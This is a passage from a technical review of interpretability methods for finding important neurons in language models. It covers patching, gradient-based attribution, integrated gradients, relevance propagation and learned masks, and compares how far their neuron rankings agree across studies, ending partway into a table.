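| Zero | Does the model need this unit's output here at all? | −5 |
| Average over many inputs | Does it matter that the value here differs from the usual one? | −1 |
| Value on the matched prompt | Does the unit carry the difference between the two prompts? | 0 |

An intervention can replace a unit's activation with zero (zero ablation), with its average (mean ablation) or with its value on another input (resample ablation). When the replacement comes from a chosen counterfactual prompt, the method is usually called activation patching. Mueller and colleagues favour patching because it only gives a unit values that it actually takes. Zero may be far outside a neuron's normal range, so zero ablation can do damage by putting the model in an unfamiliar state as well as by removing information. Optimal ablation replaces the activation with a learned constant, chosen to keep the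 model's loss as low as possible.

The units that patching finds depend on the counterfactual prompt. In a standard test, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with *Mary*. If the counterfactual prompt swaps the two names, patching finds units that track which person is the recipient. If it replaces *Mary* with a random name, patching also finds units that only distinguish names that appear in the sentence from names that don't.

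### Corrupting a clean run or repairing a corrupted one

Patching can run in either direction. Kramár and colleagues put a value from the corrupted prompt into a clean run, which they call noising. Causal tracing, the procedure of Kevin Meng and colleagues, goes the other way. It compares three runs, beginning with the clean and corrupted runs that Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe:

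1. Run the prompt normally, store every internal state, and record the answer's probability.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("Ireland", say), which lowers the probability.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one internal state restored to its stored value, and record how much of the probability returns.

If the three probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.45, restoring the state recovers half of the probability lost to the noise, since (0.45 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.5. Repeating the third step for every layer and position maps recovery across the model. High recovery turned out to be a poor guide to where an edit to the fact will succeed. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that each site needs its own run, so researchers usually apply the method to whole hidden states rather than single neurons.

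Corrupting units and restoring them can rank the same units in opposite ways. Take two units that are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If L is the larger of the two values, corrupting one unit leaves L at 1, while restoring one in the corrupted run raises L from 0 to 1. If L is the smaller of the two, corrupting either unit lowers L to 0, while restoring only one leaves it at 0. Corrupting one unit at a time therefore misses spare units, such as the six *an* neurons, and restoring one at a time misses units that only work together.

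### Estimating interventions from one gradient

The compute needed for direct interventions grows quickly. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron values to test on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron separately at each token. Each test requires a forward pass, or one complete run of the model.

A backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the derivative ∂L/∂n for every unit at once. The plain derivative measures how sensitive L is to a unit, and ignores how far the unit moves in practice. A neuron that never leaves the range 0 to 0.01 can have the largest derivative in the model. Multiplying by the activation corrects for this, and the product n × ∂L/∂n estimates how much L would lose if the unit went to zero. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, does the same for any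 replacement value:

I(n) ≈ (n(x′) − n(x)) × ∂L/∂n

Here x is the original prompt, x′ is the counterfactual, and the derivative comes from the run on x. The formula is a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces the curve relating L to the unit's value with the tangent to that curve at the unit's value on x. Scoring every unit in the model takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

Kramár and colleagues found two ways this linear estimate produces false negatives, units with a large true effect but a small estimated one. One is saturation. Suppose an attention head scores one position 10 points above the only other one, so the first position's attention weight is 0.99995. At that point the slope of the weight with respect to the score is only about 0.000045. Patching a query or key (the two vectors whose match sets the score) might remove the 10-point gap and drop the weight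 to 0.5, but the linear estimate of the drop is 10 × 0.000045, or 0.00045, which is too small by a factor of about 1,100.

The other cause is cancellation. A unit may raise L directly and also trigger a later layer that lowers it. If the direct effect is 5.35 and the indirect effect is −4.35, the total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 20 percent, giving −5.22, the estimated total is only 0.13. Among the worst misses in Pythia-12B, an open model, Kramár and colleagues found one neuron whose direct effect was 5.35 times its total effect, as in this example, and another with a ratio of 12.2.

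The improved method, AtP\*, corrects each problem separately. For queries and keys, it computes the patched attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only after that, which adds less compute than two forward passes. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates. Blocking the gradient through the layer that compensates for a unit reveals the unit's direct effect.

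Kramár and colleagues tested methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes each method needed to find the units with the largest true effects. The count included a final check of each candidate by real patching. Attribution patching clearly beat the non-gradient alternatives, such as patching random groups of units, and AtP\* usually did better still. The correction for cancellation helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the units affected by cancellation vary from prompt to prompt. For ranking neurons over a whole set of prompts, they recommend attribution patching without this correction.

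The final check removes false positives but cannot find important units that the estimate ranked near the bottom. To account for these, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining units and use the results to calculate an upper limit on the largest effect missed, which few rankings include.

### Integrated gradients

Another remedy for saturation is to average the gradient over a range of values. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to score the inputs of a network F, such as pixels. They move the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to its actual value x and add up the gradients on the way:

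score of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives a score of 0, although moving x from the baseline of 0 to 2 changes the output by 1. Integrated gradients multiplies the change in x by the average gradient along that path. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

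The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a sum over m steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5 percent of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the scores add up. Work on language models often uses fewer steps. Eswar and colleagues used 16, and Mueller and colleagues used five.

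*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* applies the method to feed-forward neurons, with zero as the baseline and the answer's probability as F. *Truth Neurons* (2025) extends it to attention modules to look for neurons related to truthfulness. If one neuron moves while the others stay fixed, completeness makes its score equal to the effect of zero ablation, but the score takes many times more computation. The method saves time only when many neurons move together and each gradient computation covers all of them. Their scores then add up to the effect of zeroing the whole group, and the path determines how that effect is divided among them.

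Attribution methods can disagree even in a small case. If the output is the smaller of two neurons' activations, which are 1 and 3, zeroing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so zero ablation scores both neurons 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the neuron with activation 1. The Shapley value, which averages each neuron's effect over every order of adding the neurons, gives each of them one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these last two answers "somewhat subjective".

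### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with L at the output and passes it back through the network, with each layer dividing its share among its inputs according to fixed rules. A unit's relevance is its activation aᵢ multiplied by a coefficient ρᵢ, so the method amounts to gradient times activation with an altered gradient. The rules that Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, list for transformers mostly hold one factor of a product constant:

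- Normalisation layers divide by a number that depends on the input. The rule treats that number as fixed.
- An activation function multiplies its input by some factor between the two values. The rule keeps this factor and ignores its slope.
- A gate multiplies two branches, and an ordinary gradient would give each branch full credit for the product. The rule gives each half.
- Attention weights stay fixed, so relevance flows only through the content that a head moves.

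RelP replaces the gradient in attribution patching with ρ and still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts about who received an object. The correlation with real patching for the outputs of whole feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

The figure of 0.006 and the good results on Pythia are for different kinds of units. Kramár and colleagues patched single neurons and the vectors of single heads, and warned that a linear approximation might be poor for entire layers, whose values change much more. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about neuron rankings, and RelP's excellent result may not carry over to them either.

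Fixing the attention weights also removes any relevance a unit would get from changing where a later head attends. AtP\* takes extra steps to measure this effect, so the two methods can disagree about a unit that matters only in this way, even when both work as intended.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. This objection is weaker for scores of internal units, which should depend on how the network computes the function. But people still choose the rules, and the scores change with them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes its rules from Arora and colleagues and computes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, so its scores estimate repair to the output instead of damage.

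### Subtracting what other prompts share

Neurons that support basic grammar, or that detect a request for a single letter, can have a large effect on the answer to every question, so they will score high for any concept. Contrastive scoring corrects for this by taking a unit's score on inputs that contain the concept and subtracting its score on matched inputs that lack it. A neuron that scores 0.90 on both harmful and harmless requests ends with 0, while one that scores 0.30 on harmful requests and 0.05 on harmless ones ends with 0.25 and ranks higher.

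Eswar and colleagues use this approach to look for rows of weight matrices involved in refusal. They compute relevance and integrated gradients for the refusal margin on matched pairs of harmful and benign prompts, then contrast the scores, expecting this to cancel the processing common to both. Attribution patching also compares two prompts, but it multiplies the difference in activations by one gradient. It therefore gives a score of zero to a unit that has the same activation on both prompts but influences the output only on the harmful one, while contrasting the scores gives that unit a nonzero value.

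Chen, Dejl and Toni reduce the score of a shared neuron instead of subtracting anything. They multiply each neuron's integrated-gradient score by

log(number of queries / (number of queries that select this neuron + 1))

With 100 queries, the factor is 3.9 for a neuron that only one query selects and about zero for a neuron that all of them select. They also delete a list of common neurons, many of which promote option letters or words like *the*. To test this on Llama-2-7B, they suppressed the chosen neurons and divided the change in the answer's probability by the change for unrelated questions. For school subjects, the ratio was only 1.1 with integrated gradients alone, so most of what the raw scores found there was general-purpose. Both corrections together raised the ratio to 5.6. For questions in particular languages, it rose from 2.2 to 36.0.

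The contrast gives a score of zero to a unit that matters equally for refusal and for answering harmless requests. That suits an engineer who wants to avoid damaging other behavior, but the list will leave out part of the refusal mechanism.

### Learned masks

All the scores so far treat units one at a time, or divide credit among them by a formula. A learned mask searches for a set. Each unit gets a number zᵢ between 0 and 1, and its value becomes zᵢnᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)vᵢ, where vᵢ is the replacement value. The model's weights stay frozen while training adjusts the masks to minimise

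KL(original predictions, masked predictions) + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term preserves behaviour and the second pushes masks towards zero. Training may leave many masks at values like 0.3, which makes it unclear whether those units belong to the set. The Hard Concrete distribution, which Christos Louizos and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes such values less likely. It draws each mask at random from a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, typically −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Masks are then often exactly 0 or 1, but the parameter that controls the probability of each value still has a useful gradient. The penalty becomes the expected number of masks above zero.

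A mask of this kind is meant to select a small sufficient set of neurons. Like an L1 probe, it tends to keep only one of several redundant neurons, so deleting that neuron may not change the output.

### The cost of each method

The table gives the number of passes for one prompt or one pair of prompts. The last column gives this number for all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, at a single position.

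| Method | Passes for N units in L layers | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation, patching, causal tracing | N forward, plus one or two | about 459,000 forward |
| Gradient × activation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Attribution patching, RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| AtP\* on neurons | 2 forward, L + 1 backward | 2 forward, 33 backward |
| Integrated gradients, m steps, one layer at a time | m × L forward and backward | 512 of each for 16 steps |
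| Learned mask | 1 forward, 1 backward per training step | depends on training length |

In practice, these figures scale with the number of prompts. Ranking neurons with a fast estimate and then actually patching the top 1,000 takes about 1,000 passes per pair, so most projects have enough compute to partly verify a ranking.

### What the benchmark found

Mueller and colleagues compared most of these methods on finding circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. Each method scores the connections, or edges, of a model. The benchmark keeps the top-scoring edges, from 0.1 percent to all of them, patches the rest with counterfactual values, and computes

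f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. The table gives the average distance of f from 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better. The first three columns use the task with Mary and John, and the last uses easy school science questions.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 8B, science |
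|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| The same with integrated gradients, by inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| The same with integrated gradients, by activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

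Integrated gradients along a path between the two inputs did best on average. The failure of exact patching on Qwen is more surprising, because the gradient methods are designed to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues gave it fewer examples because it is so slow, which may explain part of the gap. But exact patching also measures the effect of each edge alone, which need not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once, so a ranking that is accurate for every single intervention can still select a poor set.

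The last row is only weak evidence against rankings of units, because keeping a component also keeps all its outgoing edges, which makes circuits built from components look large on this measure. Scores also depend on the replacement values. Attribution patching of edges scored 0.29 on GPT-2 with average values and 0.03 with counterfactual ones, but the evaluation also used counterfactual values, which favoured methods that did the same.

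The benchmark became the basis of a competition later that year. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the strongest entries for circuits combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable contributions.

### Learned features as units

All of these methods also work on the features of a sparse autoencoder. To zero a feature, a researcher encodes an activation vector into features, sets the target feature's strength to zero, and puts the decoded vector back into the model. Chen, Cao and colleagues did this for facts in Gemma-2 models in *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025). Removing one strongly active feature of the residual stream cut the answer's probability by about 60 percent, roughly three times the effect of removing a single neuron.

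The comparison is uneven because the residual stream holds the accumulated output of every earlier layer, whereas a neuron belongs to a single layer. Reconstruction also loses information, which could lower the probability before any feature is set to zero, so the test needs a control that reconstructs the vector without removing any features.

Mueller and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained masks to select the parts of a hidden vector that carry a given variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, then swapped those parts between prompts and checked whether the output changed as predicted. They tested plain vector components, which they call neurons although these are axes of the residual stream. For answer position on the easy science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, these components gave the predicted output 69 percent of the time on average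 across layers, compared with 55 percent for autoencoder features and 74 percent for directions trained specifically for the variable.

One reason for mixed results is that a feature's name usually comes from the text that activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate input features, which respond to a concept, from output features, which make the model produce it. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its direction most favours when read straight into the vocabulary. They then compute two scores:

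- The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on the list.
- The output score comes from amplifying the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". It is the rise in the probability of the best-ranked token from the list, weighted by that token's rank.

Of the 2,600 features tested in Gemma-2 2B and 4,200 in the 9B version, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in roughly the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third. One feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for forms of the word *primary* and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat *school*, as though *primary* had come just before. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for *hair*, so an activation statistic for *hair* could easily have missed it. Amplifying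 it to a suitable strength made the model produce a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose features for steering, which means amplifying a feature to push the text towards a concept. Keeping only features with a score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a 20-token continuation from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Filtering at random did not help. This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same token list.

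AxBench, a separate steering benchmark that also grades fluency and how well the output follows instructions, is a better check. Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over its published scores for autoencoder features. Some of that gain comes from their rerun, which scored higher than the published results even without filtering. Compared with the unfiltered rerun, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07 at both layers.

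*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds, across several tasks and methods, that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering. It traces part of the problem to feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides one concept among several features. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the concept tend to steer about equally well, including some that are missing from a top-k list.

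## Measuring how often the methods agree

The engineer's two lists of fifty neurons had about a dozen in common. Whether that is strong or weak agreement depends on how many neurons there were to choose from and how stable each list is. If half of one method's list changes when it is run on new text, we can hardly expect a different method to share much more than half of that list.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

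If two methods each pick k of n units at random, their lists share k²/n units on average, because each unit on one list has a k/n chance of appearing on the other. Two lists of fifty would share an average of 3.3 units if drawn from the 768 components of a BERT layer, but only 0.17 if drawn from the 14,336 feed-forward neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The engineer's overlap of twelve would be less than four times the chance level in BERT and about 70 times in Llama.

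Most studies report Jaccard overlap, the number of units on both lists divided by the number on either. If each list holds a fraction p of all the units, chance Jaccard is about

J = p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

The Jaccard overlap expected between two random lists is about 0.005 for the top 1 percent of units, 0.05 for the top 10 percent and 0.18 for the top 30 percent. An overlap of 0.15 is therefore thirty times chance for the top 1 percent but below chance for the top 30 percent.

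Jaccard overlap (J) is also lower than the fraction of each list that appears in the other, which is 2J/(1 + J) for lists of equal length. The engineer's two lists of 50 neurons have 12 in common, or 24 percent of each list, but their Jaccard overlap is 12/88, or 0.14. Researchers use both measures and sometimes confuse them.

*Rewired or Gated?* (2026), which compares attention heads before and after instruction tuning, calculates the exact probability that two random lists would share at least as many heads as the real ones do. This test, based on the hypergeometric distribution, assumes that every unit is equally likely to be listed, which is often unrealistic. Two methods that choose at random from the same quarter of the layers will share, on average, four times as many units as the formula predicts. A layer-matched control corrects for this.

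The same paper warns about lists that are not independent. It used one score to select the heads that it then tested by patching and ablation, so the overlap between those sets does not show whether the methods agree. The same problem arises when a researcher saves time by patching only the 1,000 neurons that a gradient estimate ranked highest.

### Rank correlation and the top of the list

Some studies compare whole rankings with Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two methods put all the units in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. This correlation can be high even when the methods completely disagree about the top-ranked units. For example, two rankings of 10,000 units might be identical except that the units in places 1 to 100 in one are in places 101 to 200 in the other, and vice versa. The two top-100 lists then share no units, but the correlation is 0.99999 because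 9,800 units keep their places and the other 200 move by only 100 places each.

Two methods can also agree on the most important units when their full rankings differ. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching on the attention heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The Spearman correlation was only 0.60, but the Pearson correlation, which large effects dominate, was 0.983. The methods shared 95 percent of their top 20 heads, 90 percent of their top 50 and 91 percent of their top 150. Most heads probably have so little effect that their order is close to arbitrary, which would explain the low Spearman correlation. In this case, either method would give nearly the same heads to someone who plans to edit the top 50.

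Rank-biased overlap measures the overlap between two ranked lists at every depth and takes a weighted average, with more weight near the top. *Rewired or Gated?* reduces the weight by 10 percent per place, so the score mostly reflects the first ten or twenty heads. For lists of thousands of neurons, the weights would have to fall more slowly.

### Statistics and probes in a vote

Fan and colleagues compared six rankings of the 768 neurons in each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Two rankings came from activation statistics, Probeless and IoU. The other four came from a Gaussian probe and from linear probes with L1, L2 and elastic-net penalties. The concepts were 20 parts of speech, three semantic tags and ten types of phrase. For each concept, they compared the top 10, 30 or 50 neurons from each ranking.

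Since nobody knows which neurons are correct, Fan and colleagues scored the methods by how much they agree, on the hypothesis that neurons chosen by several methods carry more information. Each method gets two scores. The first is its average Jaccard overlap with the other methods. The second is its Jaccard overlap with a combined list, made by giving neurons points for their place on each method's list, with more points for higher places, and adding them up. The table shows the averages for parts of speech in BERT, over layers 1, 6 and 12.

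| Method | Average overlap with other methods | Overlap with combined list |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic-net probe | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 probe | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 probe | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian probe | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random neurons | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The random result matches the expected chance Jaccard, which averages 0.020 for lists of 10, 30 and 50 units out of 768. Every method scores higher than this, so the rankings clearly have something in common. But Probeless's average overlap of 0.269 means that it shares only about 42 percent of its list with a typical other method, and the Gaussian probe shares about 16 percent.

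Only the best pairs of methods match the abstract's claim that the methods "share over 60% of their rankings". Probeless and the elastic-net probe shared up to 66 percent of their top neurons, the elastic-net and L1 probes up to 64 percent, and Probeless and the L1 probe up to 55 percent. The L2 probe never shared more than 29 percent with any other method, and Probeless and IoU shared at most 30 percent, although both are simple activation statistics. Belonging to the same family is therefore a poor predictor of agreement. Changing a probe's penalty from L1 to L2 altered the list of top neurons more than replacing the L1 probe with Probeless, which uses a difference of means.

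Agreement also varied by layer and model. In BERT, the elastic-net probe's overlap with the combined list fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12, while Probeless fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. In the last layer of RoBERTa, the L2 probe rose to second place with 0.510. Fan and colleagues suggest that neurons there are highly correlated, which suits a penalty that spreads weight among similar neurons. For parts of speech, Probeless had the highest score in eight of the nine model-layer combinations.

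A method can win this vote and still be wrong. Fan and colleagues point out that several similar methods can form a "lobby" and outvote a method that found different but correct neurons. Their own panel partly has this problem, since the elastic net includes the L1 penalty and the two probes largely vote for each other. All six methods measure how neurons respond to a concept or how well a probe can decode it, not what the model uses, so a neuron that affects the output but is hard to decode from would get few votes.

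Fan and colleagues hope to avoid the problem by including many different methods, and they consider the possibility of a method finding an entirely different set of neurons "more theoretical than practical". Later work on refusal found a case very close to this.

### Two gradient-based methods, two very different overlaps

Eswar and colleagues compared rankings of weight rows in the attention and feed-forward matrices. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 of these rows. For general language modelling, they scored each row by its effect on next-token prediction and compared lists of 30 percent of the rows. These appear to be the rows each method ranked least important, because the experiment was about which rows can be removed from a model.

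The gradient-based rankings had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.63 to 0.68 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. That average includes a ranking that combines relevance propagation and integrated gradients, so it is bound to resemble both. The overlap between relevance propagation and integrated gradients was 0.49 to 0.55, which means they shared about 66 to 71 percent of each list. This is still substantial agreement, since the overlap expected by chance is 0.18.

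Ranking rows by mean activation, the average size of a row's output, gave very different results from relevance propagation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap between the two methods was 0.01 in the attention layers and 0.12 in the feed-forward layers, both below chance. Over all rows, their Spearman correlation was −0.36, so rows that scored high on one method tended to score low on the other. In Qwen3-8B, the overlap was 0.21 in the attention layers and 0.08 in the feed-forward layers. These results are limited evidence of disagreement about concepts, because mean activation, unlike Probeless, is calculated without regard to whether a concept is present.

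For refusal, Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1 percent of rows, using scores that contrast harmful requests with harmless ones. Relevance propagation and integrated gradients had a Jaccard overlap of 0.030 to 0.059 across four models and five kinds of harmful request, although zeroing either method's rows could make the models refuse more often. This means the two lists share about 6 to 11 of every 100 rows. The paper reports 3 to 6 because it treats Jaccard overlap as a share of the list. For hate requests in Llama-3.1-8B, the two lists of roughly 13,800 rows have about 1,500 in common, compared with 138 expected by chance.

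The lists for refusal and language modelling differ in length, come from opposite ends of the ranking and use different scores. Any of these differences could change the overlap, so the results don't establish that the two methods agree about language in general and disagree about refusal. Dividing each overlap by the overlap expected by chance does not make the results comparable either. The ratio is roughly 6 to 12 for refusal and 3 for language modelling, but two identical lists that each contain 30 percent of the units would only score 5.7.

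In the refusal experiment, switching methods changed the list of units for Qwen3-8B far more than switching topics from hate to crime. Relevance propagation's lists for hate and crime overlapped by 0.445, while its list for hate overlapped with the integrated-gradients list for hate by 0.049. But hate and crime are closely related, and for less similar topics, such as hate and legal advice, relevance propagation's lists overlapped by at most 0.13.

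### One method against itself

Two methods may also disagree because their lists are unstable. Eswar and colleagues tested the stability of the general rankings for Llama-3.1-8B by changing the text used to compute the scores. The table shows the Jaccard overlap between the old and new lists, each containing 30 percent of the units.

| Method | 8 text samples against 128 | Wikipedia against general web text |
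|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Mean activation | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Relevance propagation overlaps with itself by 0.65 when the source of the text changes, and with integrated gradients by about 0.5. Much of the disagreement between the two methods could therefore come from instability. Shorter lists were less stable: at 10 percent of rows, relevance propagation's overlap between 8 and 128 samples fell to 0.51. The refusal lists are ten times shorter again, and without the same check on them, nobody can tell how much of their disagreement is noise. (Stability is no sign of accuracy, since mean activation was the steadiest of the three methods but did far worse in the ablation tests.)

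*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a form of attribution patching to find circuits, the sets of connections that language models rely on when they grade text. For Gemma-3-12B, circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 22 percent on restaurant and business reviews and 26 percent on comparisons of chatbot answers, while random sets of connections overlapped by 0.5 to 6.8 percent. An overlap of 20 percent with another method's circuits would therefore be nearly as high as this method's overlap with itself.

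*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched for circuits repeatedly in five Pythia models, using different kinds of input. Circuits from the same kind of input overlapped more than circuits from different kinds, but for attention components the Jaccard values differed by only 0.014 to 0.042. Without repeated searches on the same kind of input, all the variation might have looked like an effect of the input.

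### The same fact in other words

If a set of neurons stores a fact, a method should find roughly the same neurons however the question is phrased. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this with three methods for finding knowledge neurons. For each fact, they made a list for every wording and computed

consistency = neurons on at least two lists / neurons on any list

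Facts that scored below a chosen threshold counted as inconsistent. In Llama-3-8B, 77 percent of facts were inconsistent under all three methods, compared with 42 percent in GPT-2. The threshold matters less than these percentages suggest, because even the consistent facts scored poorly. With the original knowledge-neuron method, they averaged 0.21 in GPT-2 and 0.16 in Llama-3-8B. Over all facts, the average was about 0.13 for GPT-2, 0.11 for Llama-2-7B and 0.05 for Llama-3-8B.

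The consistency score makes agreement look worse than a comparison of two lists would. Suppose five wordings each give ten neurons, with four that appear on every list and six that appear on only one. Any two lists share 40 percent of their neurons, but the consistency score is 4/34, or 0.12, because only four of the 34 different neurons are on all five lists. Adding more wordings would lower it further.

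An editing experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that at least some of the neurons matter for a particular way of asking, and that low consistency doesn't simply mean the methods pick neurons more or less at random. For inconsistent facts in Llama-3-8B, erasing the neurons found with one wording scored 0.34 for its effect on that wording and 0.04 for its effect on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30.

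In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-J with five wordings of each of 1,000 facts. In the introduction, they report an overlap of 27.5 percent for knowledge neurons, 37.3 percent for causal tracing and 32.7 percent for a method that finds circuits, but in the detailed results they give 37.3, 32.7 and 7.2 percent for the same three methods.

Huang and colleagues conclude that individual facts cannot be localised. The overlap figures are inconclusive, partly because the overlap expected by chance differs so much between methods. Causal tracing selected 3 of GPT-J's 28 layers, so two random selections would share about 11 percent, and an overlap of 33 or 37 percent is only modest agreement. The knowledge-neuron lists held an average of 15 neurons out of about 459,000. Two random lists would almost never share a neuron, so an overlap of 27.5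 percent is thousands of times the chance level. Some of that overlap may come from general-purpose neurons that score highly on every question, which could be measured by comparing the lists for unrelated facts.

Lists based on many examples are much more stable, so a list for a broad skill can be reproducible even when lists for single facts are not. Huang and colleagues also looked for neurons related to mathematical ability by averaging scores over GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and reported an overlap of 96 percent. Wilam's lists for the Python *for* loop, which also used averages over many prompts, were nearly as stable.

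### The "hallucination neurons"

Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that a very small set of feed-forward neurons predicts when a language model will make up an answer. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Both models have 348,160 feed-forward neurons.

They asked each question ten times and kept only the questions the model got right every time or wrong every time. They then trained an L1 probe to tell these two groups apart from the neurons' contributions to their layers, and selected every neuron with a nonzero weight. They did this separately for general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions people had typed into a search engine (NQ-Open). The probes selected between 2 and 10 neurons.

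The probes could detect wrong answers. The Gemma probes scored 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on search questions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The neurons the probes selected were much less stable.

| Lists compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Five resamples of the training data | Average Jaccard 0.47 (trivia), 0.69 (biomedical), 0.45 (search) |
| L1 probe and L2 probe | 1 of 10 neurons shared (trivia), 2 of 8 (biomedical), 0 of 4 (search) |
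| Trivia and biomedical | 4 shared, Jaccard 0.286 |
| Trivia and search | 1 shared, Jaccard 0.077 |
| Biomedical and search | None shared |
| Gemma on trivia and MedGemma on biomedical | 3 shared, Jaccard 0.231 |

All the nonzero overlaps between datasets are statistically significant, but significance is easy to reach with lists this short. Two random lists of 10 and 4 neurons would share a neuron only about once in 10,000 tries, so a single match is significant even though the other 12 neurons on the two lists are different.

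Cavus and colleagues trace the instability to correlated neurons. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three Gemma experiments, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe left out, so an L1 probe could easily switch between them on a new sample. This also explains how probes can work on each other's data without sharing neurons. The probe trained on search questions scored 0.81 on biomedical questions, although it shared no neurons with the probe trained on biomedical questions.

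The study also set the selected neurons to zero. In Gemma, this lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, a statistically significant drop. But zeroing random neurons in the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2 percent, so only one percentage point of the drop was specific to the selected neurons. The significance test compared the model with and without the selected neurons, so it did not cover that one-point difference.

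### Gradients against interventions

The comparison on Llama-3.1-70B showed that attribution patching can match real patching closely. Both methods estimated the effect of replacing a single head's activation, using the same prompts and the same output. There is less evidence about how closely methods agree when they search for circuits in different ways.

*Judge Circuits* checked its gradient-based circuits against two other methods. One replaced the ordinary gradient with RelP's relevance rules and found important connections concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, at 3 to 28 times the level expected by chance. The other was ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. ACDC is the harder test because it differs more from the original method, but limited computing power restricted the ACDC comparison to a few prompts from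 one pair of tasks.

Even two versions of real patching can disagree if they measure the output differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) selected attention heads by how much patching changed the distribution of predictions, and separately by how much it changed the rank of the answer. The two sets of heads had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.075, averaged over 32 questions. The paper also measures how much the selected layers overlap, since two methods can choose the same layers but different heads within them.

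### Which comparisons are missing

The table lists the direct comparisons between methods. Overlaps are Jaccard values unless marked as a percentage, which is the share of each list.

| Methods | Units | Concept | List length | Overlap | Chance |
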